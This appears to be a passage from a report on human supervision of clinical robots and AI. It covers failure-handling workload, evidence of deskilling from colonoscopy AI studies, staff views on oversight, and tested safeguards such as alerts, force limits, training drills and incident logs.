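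Whether a failure is resolved in time also depends on which helper is assigned to it. Genua and colleagues simulated a nursing robot with one helper on site and one at a distance. The helpers resolved 95% of failures in time when software assigned each one according to its urgency and the helpers' skills, past speed and workload, compared with 78% when failures were assigned at random. The on-site helper met every deadline under both methods because the simulation never had that helper take longer than 50 seconds, which was the shortest deadline. The software also reduced the robot's idle time in a study with real people, but their main task was solving Sudoku puzzles, which is easier to interrupt than dressing a wound.

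A clinic would need to count its own calls before using any of these numbers. In the robot-led stroke sessions that Platz and colleagues filmed, the therapist interacted with the patient for about one minute in every 81, far less than the six minutes an hour assumed here. Among surgeons working with a robotic camera assistant in *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, one with 27 years of experience never had to correct the view by hand during a 16-minute procedure, while another with five years had to do so four times in 35 minutes, or nearly seven times an hour. The difference may be chance, since the comparison covers only one procedure each, but a hospital that based its staffing on its most experienced surgeon could badly underestimate the work.

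### When the supervisor is out of practice

A supervisor who takes over must be able to do the job without the machine. The best-known evidence that this ability may fade comes from a study of colonoscopy software that uses AI to mark suspected growths on the video while a doctor examines the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues published the study in August 2025, and *Augmentation or erosion?* describes its design and results.

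Nineteen experienced endoscopists worked at four Polish centres that introduced the software. The researchers compared only examinations performed without it, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 after it. This is a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Fortune (2025) reports that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised and suspected that overreliance on AI was partly responsible.

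AI may have caused the decline, but the study was observational and cannot show that it did. Nobody assigned patients at random, and the two periods may have differed in season or in the patients who came. The patients examined without the software once it was available may also have been an unusual group. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who advised against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

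A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with the software, and measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before and 27.2% after. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the software and was 36.3% afterwards, but the remaining gain disappeared after adjustment for differences between patients.

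The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The margin of error in the Norwegian result for experienced doctors allows for a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish fall. Three of the less experienced doctors also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with the software later had better quality measures, but it studied only six endoscopists.

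All of this evidence concerns spotting growths on a screen. It suggests that hospitals should watch for loss of skill, but it doesn't show how quickly a surgeon who supervises a bone-milling robot would lose the ability to cut by hand, or how quickly a therapist would lose the ability to feel when a patient's leg is tiring. Those skills are partly manual and may fade at a different rate. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* sensibly proposes testing whether trainees still perform well when the guidance is removed. Hospitals could test experienced staff the same way by scheduling some sessions without the robot.

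### What real control takes from an employer

Mache and colleagues interviewed physicians and nurses, who wanted to understand why a system acts, to have a manageable amount of checking, and to be able to disagree with the system. One nurse wanted to know "what I can do if I disagree".

Supervisors need training to understand a robot, but they also need the robot to show what it has done and what it will do next. A therapist who walks over to a stopped robot needs to see at once whether it stopped because of a force reading, a misheard word or a request from the patient.

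Of the conditions for effective supervision, employers are most likely to overlook time, because they often buy automation to save it. Several interviewees expected checking to add to their existing work, and one nurse thought it would be hard to relax after work with a system still running in the background. The researchers conclude that oversight can be technically possible but too demanding to be effective. The therapist with eight robots, for example, has a stop button for each but spends 80% of her day answering calls.

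Staff who have formal authority to stop a robot may still be discouraged from using it. If a therapist stops a robot twice in a week and her manager only asks why fewer patients finished their sessions, she will probably be slower to stop it the third time. The interviewees wanted employers to state which tasks a system may do alone, which need approval and when a person must step in. Without that, staff would be answerable for actions they could not see or interrupt.

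These were mostly expectations about software for tasks such as scheduling and referrals, from people who had volunteered to be interviewed. Their answers are better evidence of what staff think they need than of what would prevent injuries. But staff seem to need understanding, time and authority at least as much with a machine that can break a bone.

### Which safeguards have researchers tested?

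Hospitals and manufacturers can make up for some of a supervisor's weaknesses. The support for doing so ranges from experiments to common sense.

| Safeguard | What it helps with | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts from the robot | Noticing | Experiments with surgical and nursing robots |
| Automatic safe stops | Acting in time | Engineering tests under safety standards |
| Limits on force and position | Acting in time | Engineering tests; an experiment in bone drilling |
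| Training for failures | Understanding, deciding, taking over | Expert recommendation |
| Staffing ratios | Noticing, acting in time | Arithmetic |
| Incident logs | Finding out what staff missed | Expert recommendation |

With alerts, a supervisor doesn't have to watch a robot constantly. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* tested a da Vinci research robot that estimates its own uncertainty and asks a person to step in. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025) uses a similar method to return control to the surgeon when the robot meets a situation unlike those it learned from. But a robot can be wrong even when its estimated uncertainty is low, and then it won't call for help. Making robots more cautious also produces more needless calls. If each of the four exercise robots called six times an hour instead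 of three, the therapist would be busy 80% of the time, and urgent calls would have to wait behind needless ones.

Automatic stops and force limits are the only protection against hazards that happen too fast for people to react. Engineering tests can show that these safeguards work, but not that they reduce patient injuries.

Surgical robots can also have virtual boundaries that keep the tool away from nerves and vessels. Cho and colleagues note in their review that these depend on accurate alignment with the patient's body. If the alignment is off by 4 mm, the boundary is off by the same amount and can't catch the error. Combining people and machines more closely may work better. In an experiment the review describes, a system that shared control with the operator drilled holes for spinal screws better than either a person or a robot working alone.

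Several reviews call for training. *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance* recommends that clinicians learn how a system fails and when they must take over, and *At the cutting edge* adds that surgical teams need a protocol for switching to manual surgery. The obvious way to train people and test whether supervision works is to stage failures and see who catches them. Researchers already do something similar outside hospitals. In *RFM-HRI* (2026), people without clinical training searched for items in a robotic crash cart, which holds emergency supplies. A nearby operator who seemed only to be monitoring the cart secretly controlled it and made it fail. A hospital could run such exercises with its own nurses, a mannequin and the robot it plans to buy, and record how many faults the nurses catch and how quickly. The exercises should be realistic, because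 people behave differently when they feel that something is at stake.

Incident logs can show, after the fact, whether anyone is catching a robot's mistakes. Wu and colleagues want developers to report how often clinicians override or modify a system's proposals. That number is hard to interpret alone, since few overrides may mean a good robot or an inattentive supervisor. A hospital can tell the difference by comparing what staff reported with what the robot's sensors recorded. If the sensors recorded 40 sudden jumps in force in a month and staff reported two, someone should review the other 38.
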